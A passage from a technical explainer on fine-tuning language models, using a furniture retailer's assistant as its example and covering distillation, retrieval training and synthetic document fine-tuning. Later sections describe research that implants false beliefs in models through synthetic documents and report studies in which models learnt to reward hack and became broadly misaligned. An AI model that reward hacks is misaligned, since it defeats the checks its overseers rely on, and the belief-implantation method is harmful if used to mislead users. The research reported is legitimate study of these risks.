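The first term is very hard to estimate, because doing so requires a short program that solves the task without any pretrained model. The experiments therefore estimate only the second term.

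When a program contains training examples or a prompt, the model itself compresses the text, which then takes up about

$$-\sum_t \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \text{ bits}$$

so examples that the model already predicts well need very little space. The pretrained models came from the end of the main pretraining stage, before midtraining could add further instruction data.

| Task | Model | Result | Program length |
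|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Olmo 3 32B | 72.2% correct | 4,358 bits |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Olmo 3 32B | 78.4% correct | about 1.2 million bits |
| English to French | Olmo 3 7B | translation score up from 22.6 to 34.4 | 3,992 bits |
| Following layout rules (IFEval) | All three models tested | each model's best score | just over 10 million bits |

The shortest programs are tiny. In the first row, the Python script takes up at least 2,832 of the 4,358 bits, which leaves at most about 1,500 bits, or under 200 bytes, for the examples. The retailer's 4,000 prices would need about 26 times as much space as those examples, because a pretrained model can't predict them.

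The layout task needed the longest program in the table, although it is the closest to pure format. IFEval combines requests with rules such as writing only in lower case or using no commas, and the figure is for the best score each model reached. A large first improvement often takes little information, but following many exact rules can take far more.

Including the target score in the definition helps reconcile the earlier findings. Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2% in mathematics with about half a kilobyte, but needed about 275 times as much to gain another six points. Raghavendra and colleagues could therefore be right that accuracy keeps rising with more data, and Zhou's group could also be right that a little data can achieve a lot.

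Vergara-Browne and colleagues also dispute using the output layer to test superficiality. That layer has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, so storing a change to it takes a long program, and the method still scored poorly in mathematics. The gap that Chen and colleagues found shows how little editing that layer can do, not that the rest of the base model lacked the ability.

Full post-training made good performance much easier to reach. Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. Afterwards, going beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. However, post-training had included training data for the same benchmarks, which may explain part of the drop in program size.

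The restated hypothesis sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be, so no single result could refute it. Program length also does not measure the work of finding good examples, which Zhou and colleagues describe as considerable and hard to scale up.

### Choosing examples and testing the result

A developer should try a prompt first, because it takes little work and shows whether the model can already produce the format. The retailer could describe the house style, add two or three sample replies and test the assistant on a hundred varied questions. If it nearly always complies, the prompt may be enough. Fine-tuning becomes worthwhile if the instructions are long enough to add noticeably to the cost of every reply, or if the assistant follows them only sometimes. Prompting is less dependable with some models than with others. Chen and colleagues found that URIAL often made a Qwen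 base model end its reply immediately.

If the retailer does fine-tune, 100 to 200 varied examples are a sensible start. It can then double the number until style errors on new questions stop falling. For a single style, that will probably happen before 1,000 examples, as several hundred exchanges were enough to teach Gemini a tone. Small models may need more. Zhou and colleagues found that training their 7-billion-parameter model was more stable with 2,000 examples than with 1,000. The examples should cover every layout the assistant has to produce. Adding six examples markedly improved LIMA's responses to requests for a particular structure, even for kinds of document that the examples did not include.

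The replies should contain only facts that the model already recalls or that appear in the prompt. Training only the attention weights may give some further protection.

Someone also has to read the fine-tuned model's replies to judge their quality. As LIMA trained, its predictions of held-out Stack Exchange text got worse while its replies got better, so the researchers chose the final version by reading replies to 50 prompts.

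Format and correctness need separate scores. If layout errors level off after a hundred examples but correctness keeps improving, the target includes an ability as well as a format. The developer can then give the untuned model a good prompt and sample many answers to the same problem. If a few are right, training can make right answers more frequent. If none are, the model probably needs worked solutions from a better source, further pretraining or a tool such as a calculator.

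The training loss offers another clue, through excess description length, the measure of absorbed information in *Bits That Count*. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define it for $n$ examples as

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

where the first term is the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, and the second is the finished model's average loss on new examples. In their toy models, learning a format produces a brief burst of excess loss at the start. If the excess persists over thousands of examples, the model is probably learning more than format. The measure needs new examples of the same kind as the training data, and LIMA's experience suggests that it can't replace reading the replies.

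A disposition is harder to recognise, because a model can pass every test that resembles its training. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to stop it barking, it explained how to give the dog an antihistamine. LIMA could write a refusal but did not reliably refuse when it should have, and training on more refusals of the same kind may not fix this. The retailer should therefore test honesty separately from style, using situations that its sample replies do not cover.

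## How can one model get both new knowledge and the right behaviour?

A chat model that trains on raw documents learns some of their content but usually gets worse at following instructions. If the furniture retailer trains its assistant on the assembly manuals, the assistant may learn which bolt fits which shelf but start exceeding the three-sentence limit. Developers can reduce this damage by changing the order of training, or repair it by using the original chat model as a teacher. They can also leave the facts in an index and train the model only to find and use them.

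### What raw documents do to a chat model

Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, trained the chat version of Llama 3 8B on up to a billion tokens of recent news articles. The share of instructions it followed on IFEval, the benchmark of layout rules, fell from 53.4% to 45.7% after 100 million tokens, and to 41.0% after a billion.

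It kept its general knowledge, and its score on a broad exam rose by about two points. Its accuracy in school mathematics fell from 75% to 68% when the marking ignored layout, but to 55% when the answer also had to appear in the expected format, so much of the loss was in formatting. The amount of forgetting also varies between projects. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found only low to moderate forgetting after continued pretraining on specialist text.

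Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October 2025, describes the same problem in an assistant for the company's staff. The starting model was Qwen3-8B, which followed instructions well but had not been trained on the company's internal documents. One test measured the model's knowledge of those documents, and the other, IFEval, measured how well it followed instructions.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Internal questions | IFEval |
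|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone more than doubled the score on internal questions but almost halved the score for following instructions. Thinking Machines suggest that the reinforcement learning that produced the model's chat behaviour had changed only a small part of the network, which later training easily disturbs.

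The chat data in the third row is a form of replay. Qwen's pretraining text is not public, so the company took prompts from an open collection and had Qwen3-8B itself write the replies. These replies protected chat behaviour better than replies from the larger Qwen3-32B. But no mixture kept the model at its original 85%. With LoRA, the model learnt less from the documents and still lost some instruction-following.

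Fine-tuning a model on its own replies can still make it worse at following instructions. When the company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers that the same model had just written, its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. A possible reason is that each batch is a small sample that differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so each update moves the model a little. After many updates, the saved answers no longer match what the model would write.

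### Training the base model first

A developer with access to the base model can train that on the documents and do the instruction tuning afterwards. Full post-training is expensive, so Jindal's team took a shortcut. They subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's and added the difference to a base model that had trained on the news:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base+news}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

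The resulting model followed 57.8% of the IFEval instructions after a billion tokens of news, more than the original chat model. But it scored only 50% in mathematics under the strict format, compared with 75% for the original chat model. It scored 73% when the marking ignored layout. Jindal and colleagues' results show that the shortcut restores much of the chat behaviour. They did not test the model on the news itself, so their results don't show how much of it the model learnt.

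Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) tested both new knowledge and capability in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They taught Qwen3-14B five false claims through synthetic documents, either by training the chat model directly or by training the base model and adding the resulting change to the chat model, which they call grafting. Direct training gave a belief score of 93 out of 100 but cut average capability, including instruction-following and tool use, from 78.9 to 63.6. Grafting gave a belief score of 82 and left capability at 78.1. An earlier version of the directly trained model had about the same belief score as the grafted one, but its capability had already dropped to 66.3.

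Direct training also made the model worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones. In a related experiment, the directly trained model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% for the grafted model and 1% for the original. A shop assistant with this fault might go along with a customer who asks about a sofa the shop has never sold.

Adding weights only approximates training in the proper order. Nutter and colleagues also trained a base model on synthetic documents and then post-trained it on a modest 200,000 examples. That model solved 92% of school mathematics problems, compared with 65% for the grafted model and 3% for a chat model that trained on the documents last.

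Both routes require the weights of the base and chat versions of the same model. A retailer that fine-tunes a closed model through a provider's service has neither set of weights, and some open models are released only as chat versions.

### Distillation from the earlier model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In ordinary distillation the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to predict them. The student then practises only on text that a better model wrote, and gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation the student writes and the teacher marks:

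1. The student receives a prompt and samples a reply.
2. The teacher reads the reply and computes, for every token, the probability that it would have given to that token at that point.
3. Each token gets a reward equal to the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with high rewards more likely and tokens with low rewards less likely. The student then writes new replies, and the process repeats.

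Averaged over the student's own replies, the negative of this reward is the reverse KL divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{T}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{T}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the student and $p_{\text{T}}$ the teacher. Suppose a user has asked for a reply without commas. If the student gives a comma a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, writing the comma earns $\ln 0.01 - \ln 0.5 \approx -3.9$. A token on which the two agree earns zero.

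The divergence is called "reverse" because the student generates the samples, and it is penalised for writing something the teacher would not. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers instead penalises the student for missing something the teacher would write. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, which protects old facts, also compares a model with an earlier copy of itself, but on fixed training examples.

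Scoring every token gives a model far more feedback than scoring only the whole reply. In an example from a Thinking Machines post, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooked that they would melt. The words that began the wrong line of reasoning received the heaviest penalties, and the final answer received almost none because it followed from the earlier words. The Qwen team, cited in the same post, raised a model's result on a mathematics competition to 74.4% with 1,800 processor-hours of on-policy distillation, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours to reach 67.6%. The method has since spread to large models, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learns from more than ten specialist teachers.

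For the company assistant, the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, and the prompts were general chat requests unrelated to the company. Distillation raised the IFEval score from 79% to 83%, two points below the original model's score. It also raised the score on internal questions from 36% to 41%, although this stage used no internal documents. The model had probably stored the relevant facts already and became better at answering questions about them.

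The choice of prompts matters because the teacher is the original model, which wasn't trained on the company's documents. If the prompts had been about those documents, the teacher would have given low probability to correct answers, and training would have pushed the student away from what it had just learnt. The student also has to be trained on the facts before distillation, because on-policy distillation can only adjust the probability of text that the student sometimes generates.

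The result comes from one model and one company's private test, on which even the final version got 59% of questions wrong. In *Pailitao-MMSearch*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a weaker recovery at the Chinese retail group Alibaba. They trained a much smaller Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on product data and then distilled from the original model. The IFEval score fell from 54.5% to 39.4% after the product training and rose to 47.3% after distillation, while a mathematics score fell from 55.2% to 16.2% and then rose to 32.6%. The paper says the differences on both tests were not statistically significant, but it doesn't make clear which models were compared.

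The teacher should be closely related to the student. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried several teachers for the same student, the base version of Qwen3-8B, using mathematics problems as prompts.

| Teacher | Mathematics | Seven other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the student after reinforcement learning | +14.2 points | +0.8 points |
| Copy of the student after supervised fine-tuning | +13.0 points | −4.1 points |
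| Larger base model (14 billion parameters) | +0.2 points | −1.1 points |

The student learned from its own replies in all three runs, so that alone did not protect its other abilities. After document training, the original chat model is a natural choice of teacher because it differs from the student mainly in not having had the training that did the damage. But Xu and colleagues did not test this case, because they trained no model on documents.

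### Training a model to use documents it is given

The opposite arrangement keeps the facts in an index and trains the model to use them. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, fine-tuned models on questions that came with several documents, some useful and others distractors like the near misses that a real search returns. Each sample answer laid out the reasoning step by step and quoted the relevant passage word for word. This training improved results on medical questions, questions that require combining several facts, and a test of using software interfaces.

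Some of the training examples in this method contain only distractors. *A Comparison of LLM Finetuning Methods & Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains that this forces the model to rely on its internal knowledge. That may suit medicine, where much of what the model remembers is still true. It would be a mistake for the retailer's prices, because the assistant would learn to quote a price from memory whenever the search fails. In the retailer's distractor-only examples, the right answer would be that the assistant can't find the price.

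A model can also learn through reinforcement learning to run the search itself, as in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The model reasons about the question and, if it lacks information, writes a query between two markers. The system runs the query and adds the results to the text. The model can then search again or answer, up to a fixed number of actions. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to write sample searches.

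The retrieved passages become part of the text, but the model didn't write them, so Jin and colleagues leave the passages' tokens out of the loss. Training then changes how the model searches and reasons without teaching it to reproduce the passages. Their method beat ordinary retrieval methods by a relative 41% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

Several papers from 2026 improve on this. *SIGHT* (2026), *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) and *SearchGym* (2026) report the average percentage of exactly correct answers to factual questions for 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

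| Method | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No search, no extra training | 13.4 | *SearchGym* |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 21.5 | *SIGHT* |
| Ordinary retrieval | 24.1 | *SearchGym* |
| Search-R1 | 32.4 to 35.7 | *SIGHT*, *SearchGym* |
| SIGHT | 37.3 | *SIGHT* |
| SAPO | 44.2 | *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* |
| SearchGym | 47.2 to 49.5 | *SearchGym* |

The scores come from different papers, each of which favours its own method, so the order of the last three is uncertain. The gap between ordinary retrieval and trained search is more reliable because it appears within a single paper. It was especially large on some sets of questions that need several facts. On one such set, *SearchGym* reports 25.5% for ordinary retrieval, 39.7% for the base-model version of Search-R1 and 54.1% for its own method. The best of these small models still answered only about half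 of all the questions correctly.

### Training a model to say that it does not know

Search-R1's reward is zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. A prompt may not be enough to correct this. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) warned leading models that errors would be severely penalised, but the models still almost never declined to answer.

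The remedy that Mohamadi and colleagues propose is a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for an error. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer is right, and let $a$ be the reward for abstaining, which here is 0. Answering is then worth more than abstaining when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{\lambda + a}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with $\lambda = 9$, only if it is at least 90% sure. In experiments on logic puzzles, models answered readily when trained with low penalties and cautiously when trained with high ones. The formula assumes that the model can estimate its own chance of being right, which a developer has to check.

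Changing $a$ has a similar effect. With $\lambda = 1$, raising $a$ from 0 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 50% to 75%, and lowering it to −0.5 moves the threshold to 25%. This agrees with *TruthRL* (2025), which found that rewarding abstention made models abstain too often and penalising it increased false answers. *TruthRL* recommends a neutral reward, whereas *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats the reward as a setting to adjust. Adjusting it makes more sense for a business, because some errors are more serious than others. For example, giving the wrong maximum load for a shelf could injure someone, while listing the wrong available colours is a nuisance.

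The retailer's assistant mostly needs to detect when the passages don't contain the answer, which is a different skill from judging its own memory. Its training data should therefore include the same question both with and without the passage that answers it. When the assistant declines to answer, the system can pass the customer to a member of staff.

### An order of work for the retailer

The retailer should begin with the original chat model and a good index. If the assistant answers questions about the manuals well enough this way, steps 2 and 3 below are unnecessary.

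| Step | Training | What to measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Scores on every test below, as a baseline |
| 2 | Manuals, mixed with chat replies from the original model | Questions about the manuals with no passages; questions about older products; instruction-following |
| 3 | Distillation from the original model on general requests | Instruction-following; the manual questions again |
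| 4 | Fine-tuning on shop questions with passages and distractors, answered in house style | Accuracy with the right passage, with distractors added and with the passage missing; style |
| 5 | Reinforcement learning for searching and abstaining | Correct answers, errors and abstentions, counted separately; searches per question |

If the retailer has access to the base model, it can replace steps 2 and 3 by training that model on the manuals and then adding the difference between the chat model's weights and the original base model's weights. Training on house style comes after distillation because the original model, which is the teacher in distillation, doesn't write in that style and would pull the assistant away from it. The price in each example for step 4 should come from a passage.

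Each step can undo an earlier one, so the retailer should repeat all the tests after each one. If step 4 makes the model worse at following instructions, a short extra round of distillation on general requests may restore that ability, but the retailer would then have to check the house style again.

A model's replies can get high overall ratings even when it lacks knowledge. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight Qwen chat models on German medical text and blended each saved version with the original chat model to preserve its chat behaviour. A judge model's preference for the new replies reached 90% of its final gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on medical exam questions took 3.5 billion. The difference was just short of statistical significance, but preference reached that point first in five of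 the six models where the two could be compared. The early gains were mostly in clarity, helpfulness and engagement, while factual accuracy kept improving until the end. The retailer should therefore decide when to stop training on the manuals by counting how many exact facts the model gets right, such as the maximum load for each shelf, rather than by how much its testers like the replies.

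## Should the training text be documents, question-and-answer pairs or chat?

A retailer that trains its assistant on the assembly manuals can write the training text as documents about the furniture, questions with answers, or conversations between a customer and the assistant. The evidence on which works best seems to conflict. Zhao and colleagues taught invented facts to Gemini more successfully with question-and-answer pairs than with articles. But researchers who implant beliefs in models usually train them on documents, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that documents taught a model about its own intended character better than chat did. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much text each group used, which model it started from and what it tested.

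### Why a model may fail to retrieve a fact it has memorised

A 2023 experiment helps explain why questions work well. For an early part of their series *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, always giving the facts in that order, and pretrained small models on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

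The models memorised the biographies almost perfectly but could answer few of the questions. They answered far more when the biographies varied or when pretraining included questions.

| Pretraining text | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography per person | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order of facts | 41% |
| One wording, five orders of facts | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled order | 96.6% |
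| One biography per person, plus questions about half of the people | 86.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each fact from the model's internal representation at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name. The model had learnt the first of these two probabilities, and a question calls for the second:

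$$p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, city, university, subject}), \qquad p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name})$$

When the order of the facts varied, the employer sometimes came straight after the name, so the model had to connect the two. The probe could then detect the employer as soon as the name appeared. Fine-tuning on questions afterwards did not fix facts that the model had stored without this direct connection, even in a 682-million-parameter model trained on each biography 1,350 times.

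When the pretraining text included questions, the models first learnt facts from these and only later connected them with the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. Questions made up 80% of the entries, far more than in ordinary pretraining text.

A finished model is unlikely to fail so completely, because it was trained on text about many people and places in many wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies of some people also made facts about the others easier to retrieve. Their experiment still suggests why question-and-answer pairs did well for Zhao and colleagues. A pair gives the name in the question and the fact in the answer, whereas an article may not reach the fact until several paragraphs after the name. Varied documents can also teach a model to connect the name to the fact, but it takes a lot of them.

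### How developers produce synthetic documents

Few new facts come with thousands of varied documents, so developers have a language model write the documents. Most published methods for doing this come from research on false beliefs. Researchers teach a model a false claim, such as that professionals bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, to study how models act on beliefs the researchers chose. They call the method synthetic document fine-tuning, although it uses the next-token loss on whole documents, as continued pretraining does.

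The steps below follow *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), with details from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

1. A language model writes a background text of several paragraphs that describes a world in which the claim is true. The text gives reasons and consequences, so that later documents have something to agree on. If gravity follows a different law, for instance, the text has to settle whether a year is still the same length.
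2. The model breaks the background text into key facts. Sutradhar and Roger ask for six to ten.
3. It proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbook passages, and then specific ideas for each type. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses 75 types per key fact and 40 ideas per type, which makes 3,000 ideas.
4. It writes one or more documents for each idea. Sutradhar and Roger also vary the tone, the length and the prominence of the fact, so that some documents state it outright and others mention it in passing.
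5. It compares each draft with the background text and revises it. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision strengthened belief and a second round did not.
6. A filter removes drafts that are incoherent, off topic or obviously synthetic.

A model trained on these documents alone brings up the fact too often. For example, a model trained on documents about one drug might include the drug in an answer about careers in health policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by adding an equal number of ordinary web pages and by opening each synthetic document with a fixed marker, whose tokens don't count towards the loss. The model still learns the fact, but learns to bring it up mainly when the marker is present.

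Their usual set had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. Writing it with one of Anthropic's small models cost about $80 per claim.

When developers use documents to teach true information, the model may also learn the invented names and studies that make the documents look real. Kutasov and colleagues therefore told the model that wrote the documents to leave out dates, authors' names and detailed claims about the outside world. The retailer should give similar instructions, or its assistant may learn about a safety test that never took place.

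### How deeply models believe what they read

In this research, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues compared prompting, weight editing and training on synthetic documents as ways to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chat model. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. Weight editing changed selected weights to replace one association with another.

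The first test checked whether the model used a claim in tasks that did not mention it. For the cake claim, the tasks were writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training both made the model apply most of the claims, while weight editing usually failed.

Models trained on documents usually kept the claim when challenged, while prompted models often abandoned it. The researchers told the model that it had just trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Some of the document-trained models tried to convince the opposing model. Asking a Qwen model to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

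Evidence from inside the model is less clear. Probes trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones classified most implanted claims as true, whether the claims came from prompts or document training. Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test, implanting 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model. They trained new probes to find any difference between true and false statements that carried over to subjects outside the probes' training data. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Their success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words of surprise and the probes may have detected traces of that.

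The claims that training failed to instil were mostly ones that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the untrained model gave to a false claim explained about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. A shelf's maximum load doesn't contradict anything a model has already learned, so it should be one of the easier things to teach.

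To find out what makes documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones that were vague, contradicted the background text in places and contained unfilled placeholders for names. They had Claude revise these with one aim at a time. Making the documents consistent with the background text, or making them state its content more directly, strengthened belief considerably. Making them more realistic helped much less, and replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones made no difference.

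A simple calculation suggests why consistency matters more. Suppose a share $f$ of the documents give the oven temperature as 450°F and the rest give 350°F. If the model gives probability $p$ to 450°F, its average loss on that number is

$$-f\log p - (1-f)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = f$. Documents that disagree therefore teach the model to be unsure. An unfilled placeholder in the author's name looks clumsy, but it doesn't change which temperature the model learns to predict.

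With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of instruction to generate them also greatly improved performance on tasks where the claim mattered indirectly, but barely affected answers to direct questions. A developer who tests only with direct questions could mistakenly conclude that paraphrases of one page are enough.

Training on documents can make a chat model worse at telling real things from invented ones, as Nutter and colleagues found and Sutradhar and Roger confirmed with training on single facts. Sutradhar and Roger designed a method to avoid a new training run for every set of claims. They trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time, so that it would treat any fact in that position as something it knew. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new ones in 86% of answers to simple questions without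 citing the prompt. It kept most of its ability to recognise invented things, but it gave up claims under pressure more often than models trained on documents about each specific claim.

The belief tests also can't show how a belief will affect later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score) as acceptable. The documents were meant to prevent the model from becoming broadly misaligned if it later learnt to reward hack. The model expressed the belief on tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, but it still became broadly misaligned when it learnt to reward hack.

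### The same constitution as documents and as chat

Kutasov and colleagues compared documents with chat, using material about the model itself. They made several sets of documents about Anthropic's constitution, the model specification that explains how Claude should behave and why. The sets had different framings, such as what Anthropic wants Claude to be like or what Claude tends to be like. For every document, Claude then wrote a question that a lightly reworded version of the document would answer. The chat data therefore had almost the same content as the documents, and the researchers trained separate models on each format.

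Document training did better with every framing on factual recall of the constitution and on a hallucination test. It was only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues point out that open-ended answers are closer to behaviour, which chat data generally helps improve.

Researchers have suggested that documents work better than chats because of what each format normally teaches. Pretraining documents have already given the model a great deal of true information, while chat training mostly teaches it how to use what it knows. If the assistant in the training chats gives detailed answers about a text that is new to the model, the model may learn the content, but it may also learn that the assistant makes things up when people ask about that subject. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and say they don't fully understand why documents work better.

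Dang and colleagues' results give this idea some indirect support, since training on unknown answers did the most harm to answers to similarly worded questions. A more direct test would be to train a model on the documents first, then on the chats. The answers in the chats would then be familiar, so if the hypothesis is right, the chats should cause fewer hallucinations.

Which tokens count in the loss may explain part of the gap between documents and chats. Kutasov and colleagues cite Slocum and colleagues as having found the same advantage for documents, but in that earlier work synthetic chats were less effective only when the loss covered just the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice. When it also covered the user's turns, chats implanted beliefs as effectively as documents. If Anthropic's chat models were trained only on replies, changing the loss might have narrowed their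 disadvantage. Chatterjee and colleagues' experiments also give reason to question training only on replies.

### Reconciling the results

The studies used very different amounts of text. Zhao and colleagues used about 10,000 characters (roughly 2,500 tokens) for each fact. Slocum and colleagues' usual set was about 8,000 times as large for each claim, and their models typically came to believe a claim only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Their claims had several parts and often had to displace existing knowledge, so a simple new fact should need less. Question-and-answer pairs have an advantage when text is scarce, because every example trains the model to recall the fact from the name. With far more text, documents can present the fact in enough contexts to teach that connection and many others. Synthetic Mixed Training used both formats, and accuracy kept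 rising at a scale where it had levelled off with either format alone.

The starting model also matters. A finished chat model can already answer questions, but long training on documents can weaken that ability, so including questions in the mixture helps preserve it. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on their documents and then taught it to answer questions by fine-tuning it on general chat, so the documents didn't have to teach that skill. The starting model isn't the only factor, though, because Slocum and colleagues successfully trained a finished chat model on documents.

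The two studies' tests also favoured different formats. Zhao and colleagues measured whether a model could supply the right fact, which is what a model practises when it trains on question-and-answer pairs. Their results don't show whether such training also makes a model invent answers about the same subject. Anthropic's comparison tested for that, and models trained on documents did better.

For its manuals, the retailer should use both formats and state each important fact in several wordings and at different points in the text. If a shelf's maximum load always follows the same assembly steps, it could be hard for the model to recall from the shelf's name alone. If the retailer uses sample chats to teach facts, it should compare training with and without the customer's turns in the loss. Its tests should include questions about products that don't exist, since an assistant that has learnt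 to invent answers could still do well on questions about real ones.

### What a model knows about itself

Training on the constitution teaches a model knowledge, even though the constitution describes how Claude should act. A model that has never read it doesn't know what it contains, and Kutasov and colleagues explicitly call it new knowledge that they want to teach. Zhao and colleagues found that models learnt facts about personas no more easily than other facts, which also suggests that facts about the model itself should be treated as knowledge.

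This kind of knowledge can affect behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no examples of it. The training could either increase or decrease reward hacking, although the researchers describe the work as preliminary. But the effect is not automatic. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models described Claude's beliefs differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think.

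Suppose the retailer's assistant may approve refunds of up to €200 and must pass larger claims to staff. The limit is a fact about the assistant, and the retailer can teach it through documents or put it in the prompt. Asking the assistant what the limit is shows only whether it knows the rule. The retailer must test separately whether it follows the rule, for example with a conversation in which an angry customer demands €500.

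## Can pretraining data set a model's dispositions?

The rule of thumb is to change the pretraining data when the goal is to influence what a model tends to do rather than what it can state. Experiments partly support this. Adding a small share of text about well-behaved AI systems greatly changed which actions small models chose on a test, and most of the change survived post-training. But later training can change dispositions too, sometimes with little data.

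### Labelling bad text instead of removing it

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate insults as closely as it imitates useful text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) looked for a way for a model to learn from bad text without imitating it. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and pursued three aims in separate experiments: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal details such as email addresses, and following the standard style guide for Python code. For each aim, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code in the training text.

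The most successful method overall was conditional training. It puts a label $c^i$ in front of each segment $x^i$, "good" if the segment's score reaches a threshold and "bad" otherwise. Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $n$ the number of segments in the document. This is the ordinary pretraining objective on a text that happens to contain labels. Without labels, a model learns a blend of good and bad text:

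$$p(x) = p(\text{good})\,p(x \mid \text{good}) + p(\text{bad})\,p(x \mid \text{bad})$$

With labels, the model can learn the two parts separately. The developer then starts each new text with the "good" label, and the model writes only from the part with that label.

Conditional training cut the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Discarding the worst documents also worked well, but it reduced general ability more than any other method did when the target was personal details or Python style.

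Korbak and colleagues also tested adding the labels later, by taking ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and using labelled text for the rest. On personal details, where a lower score is better, models scored 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. The late-labelled models were also easier to attack. An attacking model took ten rounds of improving its prompts to bring the fully labelled model to the score that a late-labelled model reached after one round.

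Starting earlier also meant using up to ten times as much labelled text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. The researchers also trained and tested with the same scorer, so their tests would miss any fault the scorer overlooks. Following the Python style guide is a matter of format rather than disposition. The results show that labels in pretraining can strongly change what a model tends to write, but these models were too small to act as assistants.

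### Teaching a model about harm

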